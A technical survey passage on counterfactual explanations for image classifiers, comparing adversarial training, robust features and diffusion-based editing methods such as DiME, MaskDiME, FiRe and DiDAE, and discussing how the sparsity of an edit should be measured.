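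Sparsity can also make an explanation less accurate. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the total brightness differs by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 25, so a classifier that adds up the pixels and compares the total with the midpoint between the two averages is right 97.7% of the time.

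Darkening every pixel by 0.01, less than three brightness levels, gives an average cat image the same total brightness as an average dog image. An L0 penalty would instead turn the brightest pixels black, and at most about 100 of them would be enough to cross the midpoint. This sparse edit wrongly suggests that the classifier relies on those particular pixels. The classifier gives all 10,000 pixels the same weight, so the dense edit describes it better, even though the change is invisible.

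### Training the classifier to resist

Robust training changes the classifier instead of the penalty. The usual method, adversarial training, first searches for the change to each training image that does the most damage within a budget, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(y, f(z)) \right]$$

Here y is the correct label and z is the changed image. In the cat and dog example, if the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, the accuracy of the brightness rule falls from 97.7% to 2.3%. Training therefore favours a feature that survives such changes, such as the shape of the ears, even if that feature alone gives the correct label only 90% of the time. This is one reason robust classifiers are often less accurate on unaltered images.

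Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, argue that counterfactuals made directly in pixels require a robust classifier. When they searched for a counterfactual on an ordinary network, the network soon became very confident in the target class, but the edit contained only fine-grained noise. With robust networks, the edits showed recognisable features of the target class. The other common remedy is to use a generative model.

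They also tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with a method called RATIO, which adds unrelated images to adversarial training and penalises the network for being confident about them, even after a worst-case change. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was 96.2% accurate but failed on every image under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. One version of RATIO was 93.5% accurate and withstood the attack on 70.5% of images. Standard adversarial training gave 94.0% accuracy and 65.0% robustness to the same attack with a small training budget, or 90.8% and 70.4% with a larger one.

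The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet. The next table gives Boreiko and colleagues' results for five versions of ResNet-50, all with L1.5 edits and a budget of 50. "Withstands attack" is the share of images that the network still labels correctly under an L1.5 attack with a budget of 12.5.

| Training | Accuracy | Withstands attack | FID, standard photographs | FID, unusual photographs |
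|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.0% | 9.4 | 50.3 |
| Against L∞ changes | 62.4% | 2.8% | 8.3 | 39.3 |
| L∞, then L1 and L∞ | 57.6% | 39.4% | 6.8 | 23.3 |
| Against L2 changes | 57.9% | 37.4% | 8.4 | 24.3 |
| L2, then L1 and L∞ | 57.5% | 40.1% | 6.9 | 22.6 |

On unusual photographs, FID falls from 50.3 for the ordinary network to 22.6 for the last network, while accuracy falls by 18.5 percentage points. On standard photographs, the scores differ little between the networks, and edits that change almost nothing score better.

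Adversarial training seems to produce good counterfactuals only if it makes the network resistant to the kind of change that the search will use. The network trained only against L∞ changes had little resistance to L1.5 attacks, and its edits remained poor. One more pass through the training data, with L1 changes included, cut its FID on unusual photographs from 39.3 to 23.3 but lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points.

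### How much robustness is enough?

To test the effect of the training budget, Boreiko and colleagues trained seven networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The FID scores here are averages over standard and unusual images:

| Norm and training budget | Accuracy | FID, L1.5 edits | FID, L2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | 91.6% | 31.6 | 34.3 |
| L2, 0.25 | 90.8% | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | 88.8% | 31.2 | 31.7 |
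| L2, 0.75 | 84.8% | 32.2 | 32.3 |
| L2, 1 | 80.6% | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| L1, 12 | 87.1% | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 44.0 | 40.5 |

Judging by eye, they found an L2 budget of 0.1 too small, saw little difference between 0.25 and 0.75, and noticed more artefacts at 1. Of the seven networks, they preferred the one trained against L1 changes. They say the FID scores support these observations, but the support is weak. For L1.5 edits, the network trained with a budget of 0.1 scores slightly better than those trained with 0.75 and 1. The L∞ network does score worse, and raising the L2 budget from 0.25 to 1 lowers accuracy by ten points without improving FID.

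Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee good counterfactuals either. A CIFAR-10 network trained with random noise withstood L2 attacks on 71.4% of test images, yet the edits that changed its decisions were minimal and contained few features of the target class. The network most resistant to L2 attacks, at 81.7%, had an FID of 53.9 for L2 edits of unusual images, while RATIO, at 79.9%, had an FID of 26.0 (lower is better). The networks also differ in size and training data, so this comparison doesn't show why RATIO's edits were better.

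### Failed explanations or faithful ones?

Augustin and colleagues describe the noise from the ordinary network as a failed counterfactual. They expect features of the new class to appear when the decision changes, but a person cannot recognise any in the noise.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the main argument against this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but are fragile and incomprehensible to people. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is any function g of the image x. It is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each image.

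The brightness rule is useful but not robust. If g is the total brightness minus the midpoint, divided by 50, and the label y is 1 for cats, then y·g(x) averages 1. After a worst-case change of 0.01 per pixel, y·g(x) averages −1. An edit that uses this pattern looks like noise, but it correctly shows what the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real adversarial changes contain predictive patterns. They altered training images so that a network assigned them to a different class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the relabelled images. The labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network still performed well on ordinary test images. If the changes had been noise that affected only the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them. The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made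 for one network often works on another.

In a second experiment, they removed non-robust features from the training images. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), networks trained on the remaining features were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images. The non-robust features had therefore been helping ordinary networks classify.

Researchers still dispute whether these patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are real aspects of the world or artefacts, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the first answer in its title. There is also no sharp line between the patterns people can see and those they can't. The 2020 paper cites tests of two kinds of adversarial image in which people agreed with the machine's labels at rates well above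 chance.

When explaining a classifier, whether it uses a pattern matters more than whether the pattern is real. The experiments favour Ilyas and colleagues on this point, because an edit that looks meaningless can reflect a pattern that improves accuracy. Boreiko and colleagues come close to the same position when they attribute unconvincing edits of robust networks partly to the classifiers' imperfections and not to the method. The same argument would apply to the noise from an ordinary network.

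But the experiments concern large sets of images, and they don't establish that every change in a particular edit belongs to a predictive pattern. Some changes may affect the decision because the network behaves erratically on inputs unlike its training data. A developer can learn only that the decision depends on something invisible, even from a perfectly faithful edit of this kind. Finding out what it is, and whether it will still predict the class on new data, would take other experiments.

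### Does an adversarial example have to be a mistake?

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They say the two differ in meaning, since an applicant understands a change in income but nobody can make sense of a change in one pixel. They conclude that explaining a deep network requires interpreting its hidden layers, the layers between input and output.

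Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a classifier that is always right. If we start from an image of a 3 and search for the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, we will find a genuine 9. This classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

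He also explains why the search so often produces misclassified images. Training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest image with a different label is therefore likely to lie in a region without training data, where the classifier's labels are unreliable. When the input consists of a few meaningful features, the classifier tends to extrapolate better, and sparse changes are more likely to preserve the relationships between features.

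Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the edits that the methods produce, while Freiesleben compares the classifier's label with the true one. He is right that using the same search doesn't make counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples the same concept, but his criterion doesn't separate edits that explain a decision from those that don't. When the network took a dung beetle for a tiger beetle, the L1 edit corrected the label, so the result can't be an adversarial example by his definition, although the edit consisted of specks. Conversely, if adding a watermark makes a network label a pepper as an apple, the new label is wrong but the edit explains a great deal.

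His second distinction is that a counterfactual should be the closest input that changes the decision, whereas an adversarial example works even if a closer one exists. Closeness matters in an explanation because readers will take any unnecessary change for a cause. His example is a loan explanation that changes the applicant's gender as well as the features that mattered. By this strict standard, the edits of Boreiko and colleagues are not counterfactuals, because they search for the most confident prediction within a budget rather than the smallest change that flips the decision.

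### Training on counterfactuals

Adversarial training improves counterfactuals as a side effect. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) makes counterfactuals part of the training objective by running a counterfactual search repeatedly during training.

While the edit is still small, with no feature changed by more than a set limit, they treat the altered input as an adversarial example and train the network to keep the original label. (Unlike Freiesleben, they define adversarial examples by the size of the change.) Once the search reaches the target class, they compare the counterfactual x′ with a real example x⁺ of that class. Training reduces s(x′) − s(x⁺), where s is the network's score for the class. This lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real example's, so later searches have to produce inputs more like real data to reach the class.

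They tested the method on nine datasets with small networks and compared each network with a conventionally trained one. The table shows six of the results. Implausibility is the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class. Cost is the L1 size of the edit when some features must stay fixed, and validity is measured without that restriction.

| Data | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Validity, before → after |
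|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (synthetic) | −59% | −43% | 51% → 100% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99% → 68% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST digits | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |

The "up to 90%" reduction in implausibility claimed in the paper's introduction comes from the synthetic circles dataset, using a second measure that compares whole distributions. On real data, the gains are smaller with the distance measure, and the second measure's results on MNIST are too uncertain to support any conclusion. The networks also became much more resistant to attack, usually with little loss of accuracy.

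Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the larger changes that counterfactuals need on MNIST after this training to the conventional network's weakness to small adversarial edits. Once training removes this weakness, a valid counterfactual has to change the image more. A penalty on the size of the change therefore favours the edits that this training tries to eliminate, and a small average change may be a sign of a vulnerable classifier. The removal of these edits may also explain some of the fall in validity, which they expect longer searches to reduce. The method has not been tested on large photographs, where the problem is most serious.

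### Do the explanations apply to ordinary networks?

Both kinds of training produce a different classifier, so a developer who wants to explain an existing network can't explain a robust one instead. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 is 76.0% accurate and the robust one is 57.5% accurate, so the ordinary network is right and the robust one is wrong on at least 18.5% of test photographs. An explanation of the robust network's decision on those photographs can't explain the ordinary network's different decision. Even when the two networks choose the same label, they may do so for different reasons. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, robust training removes patterns that the ordinary network relies on, and the robust network's clear edits would never reveal them.

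A robust network can still suggest what to test. When Boreiko and colleagues noticed text appearing in its edits towards "Granny Smith", they traced it to watermarks in the training photographs of these apples. They then added the same watermark to test photographs and ran three networks on them, two of which had no adversarial training. Precision here is the share of photographs labelled "Granny Smith" that really show one:

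| Network | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The ordinary networks also had the fault found in the robust one, and precision fell most in the ordinary ResNet-50. But probably few photographs were affected. The percentages fit a test set with 30 photographs of Granny Smiths. If so, the ordinary ResNet-50's false identifications rose from 3 to 22, among photographs of 1,000 classes.

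The evidence that the ordinary networks respond to the watermark comes from running them on watermarked photographs, not from the robust network's edits. This check works for any visible feature that someone can add or remove. It can't uncover a faint pattern that only the ordinary network uses, because the robust network's edits wouldn't show what to look for.

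## How do methods built on generative models keep their edits small?

Robust training makes counterfactuals recognisable by changing the classifier, whereas a generative model does so without changing the classifier, by restricting the search to images it could produce. For example, a model trained on faces rarely produces a face covered in coloured specks. But a generative model also redraws the whole image, so its edits are dense unless the method confines them. Most recent methods use diffusion models and differ mainly in how they confine the edit.

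### Editing with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images a little at a time. To edit a photograph x, a method first adds random noise ε to it:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

As the step number t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so less of the photograph remains. The model then removes the noise step by step. Without any guidance this leads back to something like the original, so the method shifts each step to reduce a loss L:

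$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

Here μ is the model's estimate of the slightly cleaner image and Σ is the variance of the noise added in that step. The shift pulls the image towards the target class while the model keeps it looking like a photograph.

DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first method to make counterfactuals this way. Its loss combines a classification term, a perceptual term that compares the overall appearance of the two images, and an L1 term. Guo, Christensen and colleagues report in *MaskDiME* (2026) that DiME starts from step 60 of 200 and tries classification weights of 8, 10 and 15 to find one that flips the classifier's prediction.

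The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore completes the denoising at every step to give the classifier a clean image. Starting from step 60, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes through the diffusion model, which matches the figure of about 1,800 in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026). FastDiME, a later version, subtracts all the predicted noise at once, which is much quicker but gives only a rough estimate of the clean image.

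### Why the edits are dense

Adding noise to an image destroys its fine detail. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes 60% of the image with 40% noise, where pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A pixel that was 0.1 brighter than its neighbours is then only 0.06 brighter, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 hides the difference. Averaging over a patch of 50 by 50 pixels reduces the noise to 0.008, so a difference of 0.06 between two such patches is still clear. The shape of a face therefore survives, but the model has to generate new pores and single hairs. This changes nearly every pixel a little, even when the classifier isn't used.

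The guidance is also dense, because each step changes the image roughly in proportion to the gradient, as an L2 edit does. DiME's L1 term does not make the result sparse, because plain gradient descent leaves small nonzero changes and each denoising step adds new random noise.

An edit in a latent space can also be dense in another way, because moving in one direction there can change several attributes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier for blond hair and a diffusion autoencoder (DAE), which encodes a face, moves the code straight across the decision boundary and decodes it. In the training photographs, people with blond hair tend to be female and wear heavy make-up, so a single move can change all three attributes.

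### A penalty followed by restoration

ACE (Jeanneret et al., 2023) starts from an adversarial attack with an L1 or L2 penalty. It passes the altered image through a diffusion model while computing the gradient, which filters out changes that don't survive denoising. It then marks the places where the result differs clearly from the original, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and runs the diffusion model again to blend the edited and restored regions.

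Guo and colleagues collected published results for both versions. CelebA and CelebA-HQ contain photographs of celebrities' faces, and the last three rows are pairs of ImageNet classes. "Attributes changed" counts the facial attributes that a separate network classifies differently after the edit.

| Task | Flip rate, L1 | Flip rate, L2 | Attributes changed, L1 | Attributes changed, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
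| CelebA, smile | 97.6% | 84.3% | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| CelebA, age | 96.2% | 77.5% | 3.20 | 2.94 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| Sorrel horse and zebra | 47.0% | 81.0% | – | – |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 85.0% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Cougar and cheetah | 77.0% | 95.0% | – | – |

Neither norm gives consistently sparser edits. L1 changes more attributes than L2 on CelebA but fewer on CelebA-HQ, and the norm that flips more decisions also varies. The flip rates differ so much that the two penalties were probably not equally strong, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. The restoration step also removes faint changes under either penalty, which probably hides much of the difference between the norms that appears when edits are made directly on pixels.

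### A mask recomputed at every step

MaskDiME keeps DiME's loss but recomputes a mask at each denoising step. It takes the size of the classifier's gradient at every pixel of the current clean estimate and selects the top 5% of pixels for smiles, or the top 10% for age and for other kinds of image. Inside the mask M, the guided step goes ahead. Outside it, the method puts back the original photograph with the right amount of noise added:

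$$z_{t-1} = M_t \odot (\text{guided step}) + (1 - M_t) \odot (\text{original} + \text{noise})$$

The last step adds no noise, so the finished image differs from the original only inside the final mask. A smaller mask, usually the most sensitive half of the first, limits changes to the clean estimate given to the classifier.

The final area is larger than the selected 5%, because the method widens both masks with a 5-pixel filter to make them more coherent. On a 128 by 128 face, 5% is 819 pixels. With a square filter, a compact block of that size would grow to about 1,080 pixels, or 6.6% of the image. But 819 isolated pixels would grow to 25 pixels each, enough to cover the whole image if spread evenly. The mask is therefore small only if the sensitive pixels are already close together.

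Guo and colleagues warn that scattered gradients on ImageNet can put the mask in the wrong place. MaskDiME still flipped 99.7% of the decisions between sorrel and zebra and all of those between cougar and cheetah, while DiME flipped none in either pair.

### Keeping only the large changes

In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) search the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3, a general-purpose image generator, so they don't have to train a new generator for each dataset of natural images. They penalise the L1 and L2 distances between the current latent code and the original one, but acknowledge that these penalties cannot confine an edit to one part of the image.

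The formulas suggest two reasons. Each latent value describes a patch of the picture, so a sparse change to the code can still alter many pixels. The penalty also compares a noisy code, z_t, with the clean original, z₀. In this model z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, so the difference is t(ε − z₀) before the search has edited anything. The L1 penalty therefore applies to the noise in every latent value and cannot isolate the edited ones.

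The method instead uses a mask to localise its edits. At each step, it measures how much each pixel of the clean estimate differs from the original, smooths the resulting map, and restores the original latent values wherever the difference is below a threshold. This resembles hard thresholding applied to regions of an image. The printed formula restores the values without noise, whereas MaskDiME adds noise to match the current step.

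MaskDiME selects places where the classifier is sensitive, while this rule selects places where the picture has changed, so the two can disagree. Suppose the generator changes the pixels of some hair by 0.3 and those at the corners of the mouth by 0.2, and the score is ten times as sensitive to the mouth. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the change to the hair and undoes the change to the mouth, whereas a gradient mask could keep only the change to the mouth. When Guo and colleagues tried a pixel-difference mask in their own method, the edits spread almost as widely as with no mask.

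To make a second counterfactual of the same photograph, SCE-LITE-HQ locks the regions it changed the first time, so the search must change other regions to reach the target class. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph, this revealed that a classifier for blond hair also responded to blue eyes.

The published scores give little evidence that the mask makes edits sparser. Zeid and Bender measure sparsity by how unevenly an edit changes an encoder's description of the image, with higher scores meaning sparser edits. On blond hair, all five methods in their comparison score between 71.1 and 72.1, although DiME has no mask. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, DiME scores 65.8 and SCE-LITE-HQ 53.9. Their ablation, which changes one component at a time, varies the gradient but never removes the mask.

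### An anchor outside the mask

Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, builds named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into its denoising network. A user switches a concept on or off, and the network denoises the image to match. The method applies the new concept only where the classifier's gradient exceeds 10% of its maximum. Elsewhere, it replaces the predicted noise with the noise that would lead back to the original image.

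The comparison is with L-DVCE, an earlier latent diffusion method, on adding smiles to CelebA faces:

| Measure | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| L1 size of edit | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| L1.5 size of edit | 0.0319 | 0.0267 |
| L2 size of edit | 0.0428 | 0.0389 |
| Face detector fails | 3.8% | 2.4% |

Compared with L-DVCE, C-VCE reduces the L1 size of the edit by 31% but the L2 size by only 9%, as expected if the change became more concentrated and not just weaker. The reported sizes appear to be averages per value, because they rise with p. If an edit changed a share q of the values by equal amounts, its L1 size divided by its L2 size would be the square root of q. By this measure, C-VCE's edits are comparable to equal changes in 16% of the values, and L-DVCE's to equal changes in 28%. Real changes aren't equal, so these percentages are not counts of edited pixels.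 The mask also protects latent values, and decoding them does not reproduce the original pixels exactly.

A more basic limitation is that the classifier only helps determine where C-VCE may edit. The content of the edit comes from how the diffusion model renders a smile. The result shows that adding this smile flips the classifier's prediction, but the classifier may respond more strongly to some other change that C-VCE does not test.

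### One noise level and one connected patch

FiRe adds noise to the image once, then updates it up to 15 times at that noise level. A second kind of generative network, trained for each dataset, turns the noisy image into a clean one in a single pass, so the classifier always receives a usable image.

Because the updates accumulate, FiRe keeps every region it has selected editable in the noisy image. For the visible image, it keeps only the largest connected group of the most sensitive pixels, widens it slightly and softens the edge. Everything outside the current group comes from the original photograph, so the finished edit is always a single patch. If a classifier predicts age from the hair and the mouth, the search could edit both, but the final picture would show only one unless the patch covered both.

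Zeng and colleagues set the share of sensitive pixels for each task, at 5% for smiles, 12% for age and 20% for pacemakers in chest X-rays. The extent of an edit is therefore weak evidence of how much of the image the classifier uses.

FiRe also stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 85%, instead of using up a fixed budget. Without early stopping, the average number of attributes changed on CelebA-HQ smiles rose from 1.22 to 1.42, while the flip rate stayed at 99.9%.

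The noise level also affects sparsity. With 20% noise, edits changed 3.16 attributes and flipped 87.3% of decisions. With 40% noise they changed 1.22 attributes, and with 80% they changed 2.20, flipping 99.9% of decisions in both cases. The lowest noise level changed the most attributes, although it might be expected to preserve the photograph best. Perhaps the search had to make stronger changes when the generator could redraw little of the face.

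### How the methods compare

The next table gives published results for adding or removing smiles on CelebA. RCSB, described below, edits a region fixed in advance. Split FID compares edited versions of half the photographs with the other half.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.72 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 6.13 | 3.12 |
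| ACE, L1 | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 4.79 | 2.24 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.78 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 1.71 |

Ordinary FID favours edits that change little, so it exaggerates the benefit of a mask. DiME's FID is 4.6 times FiRe's, but its split FID is only 1.6 times as high. (Oueslati and colleagues use the same abbreviation, sFID, for a measure that compares local windows of the images, so their scores don't belong in this table.)

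FiRe's clearest lead is in how few attributes it changes. It also made the smallest edits on the pacemaker task, which involves removing a device that a classifier may use as a shortcut. Its average L1 change was 0.049, compared with 0.053 for MaskDiME, 0.058 for FastDiME and 0.088 for DiME. All four methods flipped at least 97.7% of the decisions.

Removing the mask is a better test of what it contributes. Guo and colleagues did this for smiles on CelebA, and Zeng and colleagues did the same on CelebA-HQ. "Output shift" measures how strongly the classifier's output moves from the original class to the target.

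| Method and mask | Flip rate | FID | Attributes changed | Output shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME, no mask | 100% | 15.94 | 5.71 | 0.96 |
| MaskDiME, fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 | 2.98 | 0.70 |
| MaskDiME, one moving mask | 100% | 0.71 | 2.66 | 0.81 |
| MaskDiME, complete | 100% | 0.71 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe, no mask | 95.2% | 19.13 | 2.95 | 0.88 |
| FiRe, MaskDiME's mask | 93.7% | 9.41 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
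| FiRe, its own masks | 99.9% | 3.97 | 1.44 | 0.68 |
| FiRe, complete | 99.9% | 1.98 | 1.22 | 0.62 |

In both methods, the mask roughly halves the number of attributes changed. MaskDiME can flip the decision without the mask, so the sparsity here comes mainly from the method. Both methods also shift the output more without a mask. This may be because the unmasked edit is stronger in the mouth region, or because the classifier responds to changes elsewhere in the face. Neither test distinguishes between these explanations.

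### Fixed regions and borrowed parts

RCSB, which Sobieski and colleagues published in 2024, selects the region to edit before generating anything. It finds the important pixels with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path of intermediate images, and then a generative model redraws only that region. Guo and colleagues object that a fixed region cannot follow an edit that changes shape as it develops, such as a smile. Their ablation supports this, since the fixed mask gave a much worse FID than the moving one.

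RCSB's results are better than the objection suggests. On CelebA smiles, it changed fewer attributes than MaskDiME. For cougar and cheetah, both methods flipped every decision, but RCSB had the better FID (17.2 against 37.4). RCSB uses a different generative model, which may explain its lead, so the comparison doesn't settle whether regions should be fixed. Fixing the region does make the question clear, because the result shows whether a realistic change to that region alone can flip the decision.

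Another approach copies parts of a real image instead of generating new ones. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a second photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The method replaces regions of the original with regions of the second photograph, using the network's internal representation of each, until the decision changes. The size of the edit is the number of regions replaced. This avoids introducing biases from a generator, but the explanation depends on which second photograph is used, and the combined parts may not form a believable picture.

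### Faint flips and visible ones

A high flip rate and a low FID don't guarantee that anyone can see what changed. Bender and colleagues omit FID and distance scores from their October 2026 comparison because FID is computed over a whole set of images and distance scores favour faint edits. They instead test whether a flip also works on a second classifier, trained separately to imitate the first. An edit that exploits a quirk of one network should often fail on the other.

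The comparison includes two methods from the same research group. SCE, from the 2025 paper by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, guides its search with a smoothed copy of the classifier and uses masks much as SCE-LITE-HQ does. The new method, DiDAE, describes an image by its position along a dictionary of directions, such as hair colour or sex. It changes the position along one direction to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, then decodes the result, without gradient search.

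The next table gives the results for a blond-hair classifier that had also learned to use the person's sex. The last column summarises what Bender and colleagues saw, mainly in 16 randomly chosen photographs for which they show every attempt.

| Method | Images with a confirmed flip | Share of flips confirmed | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.5% | 19.9% | faint, low-contrast changes |
| ACE | 25.0% | 32.7% | faint, low-contrast changes |
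| FastDiME | 8.4% | 28.5% | rarely flips |
| DAE | 53.6% | 95.4% | one mixed change, often weak |
| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | visible, but often with unnatural masks and textures |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 82.7% | visible change of hair colour or sex |

Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a rough total flip rate. For DiME this is about 98%, but four out of five of those flips failed on the second classifier. A diffusion model therefore doesn't reliably remove adversarial changes, even though its pictures look like photographs.

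A second classifier doesn't always confirm the flips these methods produce. In Zeid and Bender's tests, it confirmed 98% of ACE's flips for smiles and 73.3% for blond hair, but only 38.8% when hair colour and sex were linked in the training data. The confirmation rate depends on the classifier as well as the method.

SCE's high scores need a similar qualification. Bender and colleagues point out that an unnatural pattern passes the test if it fools both classifiers, and they suspect that some of SCE's textures do so. The test may also favour methods guided by a smoothed copy. Zeid and Bender confirm SCE-LITE-HQ's flips with a classifier trained in much the same way as the one that guides its search.

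In a more practical test, Bender and colleagues used the counterfactuals to retrain the classifier so that it relied less on sex. DiDAE's counterfactuals removed 35.5% of the remaining error on balanced test data, compared with 23.4% for SCE, 16.0% for DiME and 13.1% for FastDiME. These results favour visible edits over faint ones, although the SCE and DiME figures come from single runs. DiDAE also had an advantage on this dataset because its dictionary was built from labels for hair colour and sex.

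The October comparison did not include MaskDiME, FiRe, C-VCE or SCE-LITE-HQ. MaskDiME and FiRe have near-perfect flip rates, but their main results include no test on a second classifier, so it is unclear how many of their edits would also flip another classifier's prediction.

### Is the locality real?

A mask can make an explanation local even when the classifier's decision depends on the whole image. The earlier classifier, which adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels to tell cats from dogs, is equally sensitive to every pixel, so if a mask is limited to 5% of them, the choice of which 500 to include is arbitrary. An average cat image is 50 units above the decision boundary, and darkening those 500 pixels by slightly more than 0.1 each would move it across. If the chosen pixels happened to form a patch, the edit would be valid, compact and easy to see, but it would wrongly suggest that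 the classifier relies on only one part of the picture.

The October comparison suggests that this matters in practice. Bender and colleagues note that SCE's masks work only when the features occupy separate places. In the simple images of their Square dataset, the brightness of a square and that of the background can each influence the classifier. A mask can separate these, and SCE achieved confirmed flips on 92.1% of images, compared with 81.9% for DiDAE. Sex and hair colour, however, overlap on a face, and a mask cannot isolate a change in overall lighting.

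Unmasked edits contain many changes that have nothing to do with the classifier, which is the argument for using masks. Guo and colleagues ran three methods five times on the same photographs, changing only the random noise, and measured how much the results differed in appearance. The average difference was 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE. The classifier was the same in every run, so the decision did not require the changes that varied between DiME's results. A developer who saw a new background in one of those results could easily mistake it for something the classifier relies on.

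A generator's learned tendencies can also hide a feature that the classifier uses. Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on photographs of women, which are rare in CelebA. The classifier labelled the result as bearded in 74.8% of cases with L-DVCE, but in only 1.3% with C-VCE. They present this as faithfulness to the data, but someone using C-VCE to check whether a beard would affect the decision for a woman would almost never get an answer. The photographs still changed, by an average L1 distance of 0.0182, compared with 0.0156 for successful smiles, though the example images used stronger guidance.

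Both problems are real, and two simple checks would help separate them. The first is to run the generator with the same random noise but without the classifier's gradient, which would show what it changes without the classifier's influence. The second is to make an edit without the mask, copy only the changes that fall outside the mask onto the original photograph, and measure how much the classifier's score moves. If it barely moves, the mask has removed little that mattered to the decision.

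DiDAE reduces the generator's unwanted changes without a mask. It records the noise needed at each step to rebuild the photograph, so decoding an unedited image returns the original exactly. Changing one direction in the dictionary can still affect any part of the picture, but the fine detail no longer changes by default. This works well on faces, but when Bender and colleagues edited a direction related to railway tracks on ImageNet, the model often recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails.

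## In what units should sparsity be counted?

Changing one property of an image can alter thousands of its colour values. Making a 224 by 224 pixel photograph slightly brighter could raise each of its 150,528 colour values by 0.02, and adding a smile to a face could alter 9,000 colour values by 0.2 each.

| Measure | Brighter image | Added smile |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed (L0) | 150,528 | 9,000 |
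| L1 size | 3,011 | 1,800 |
| L2 size | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Properties changed | 1 | 1 |

Brightening the image is a larger edit than adding the smile under L0 and L1, but a smaller one under L2. The two are equal if we count the properties changed. An edit is sparse only relative to a set of coordinates, the numbers chosen to describe the input. Bender and colleagues specify the coordinates in their 2025 definition, which calls an edit sparse if it changes only a few features of "an interpretable latent space". Measuring sparsity therefore requires choosing both the coordinates and a way to summarise the changes in them.

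### Counts, thresholds and Hoyer sparsity

The 2023 review *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* gives L0 as the measure of sparsity and notes that some methods minimise it directly while others use L1 as a proxy. A strict count, like the one in *FCx*, counts a change of 0.0001 the same as a change of 1. Gradient searches leave small nonzero changes, so many papers count only changes above a threshold.

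*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) sets the threshold at 0.01. The paper seeks recourse, or advice to a rejected applicant about what to change, that still works after the lender updates its model. It compares its algorithm with ROAR, an earlier gradient-based method, using the same L1 cost for both. On small-business loans with 28 features, ROAR appeared to change every feature when the weight on the cost was very low, while the number of features changed by the paper's own algorithm stayed the same.

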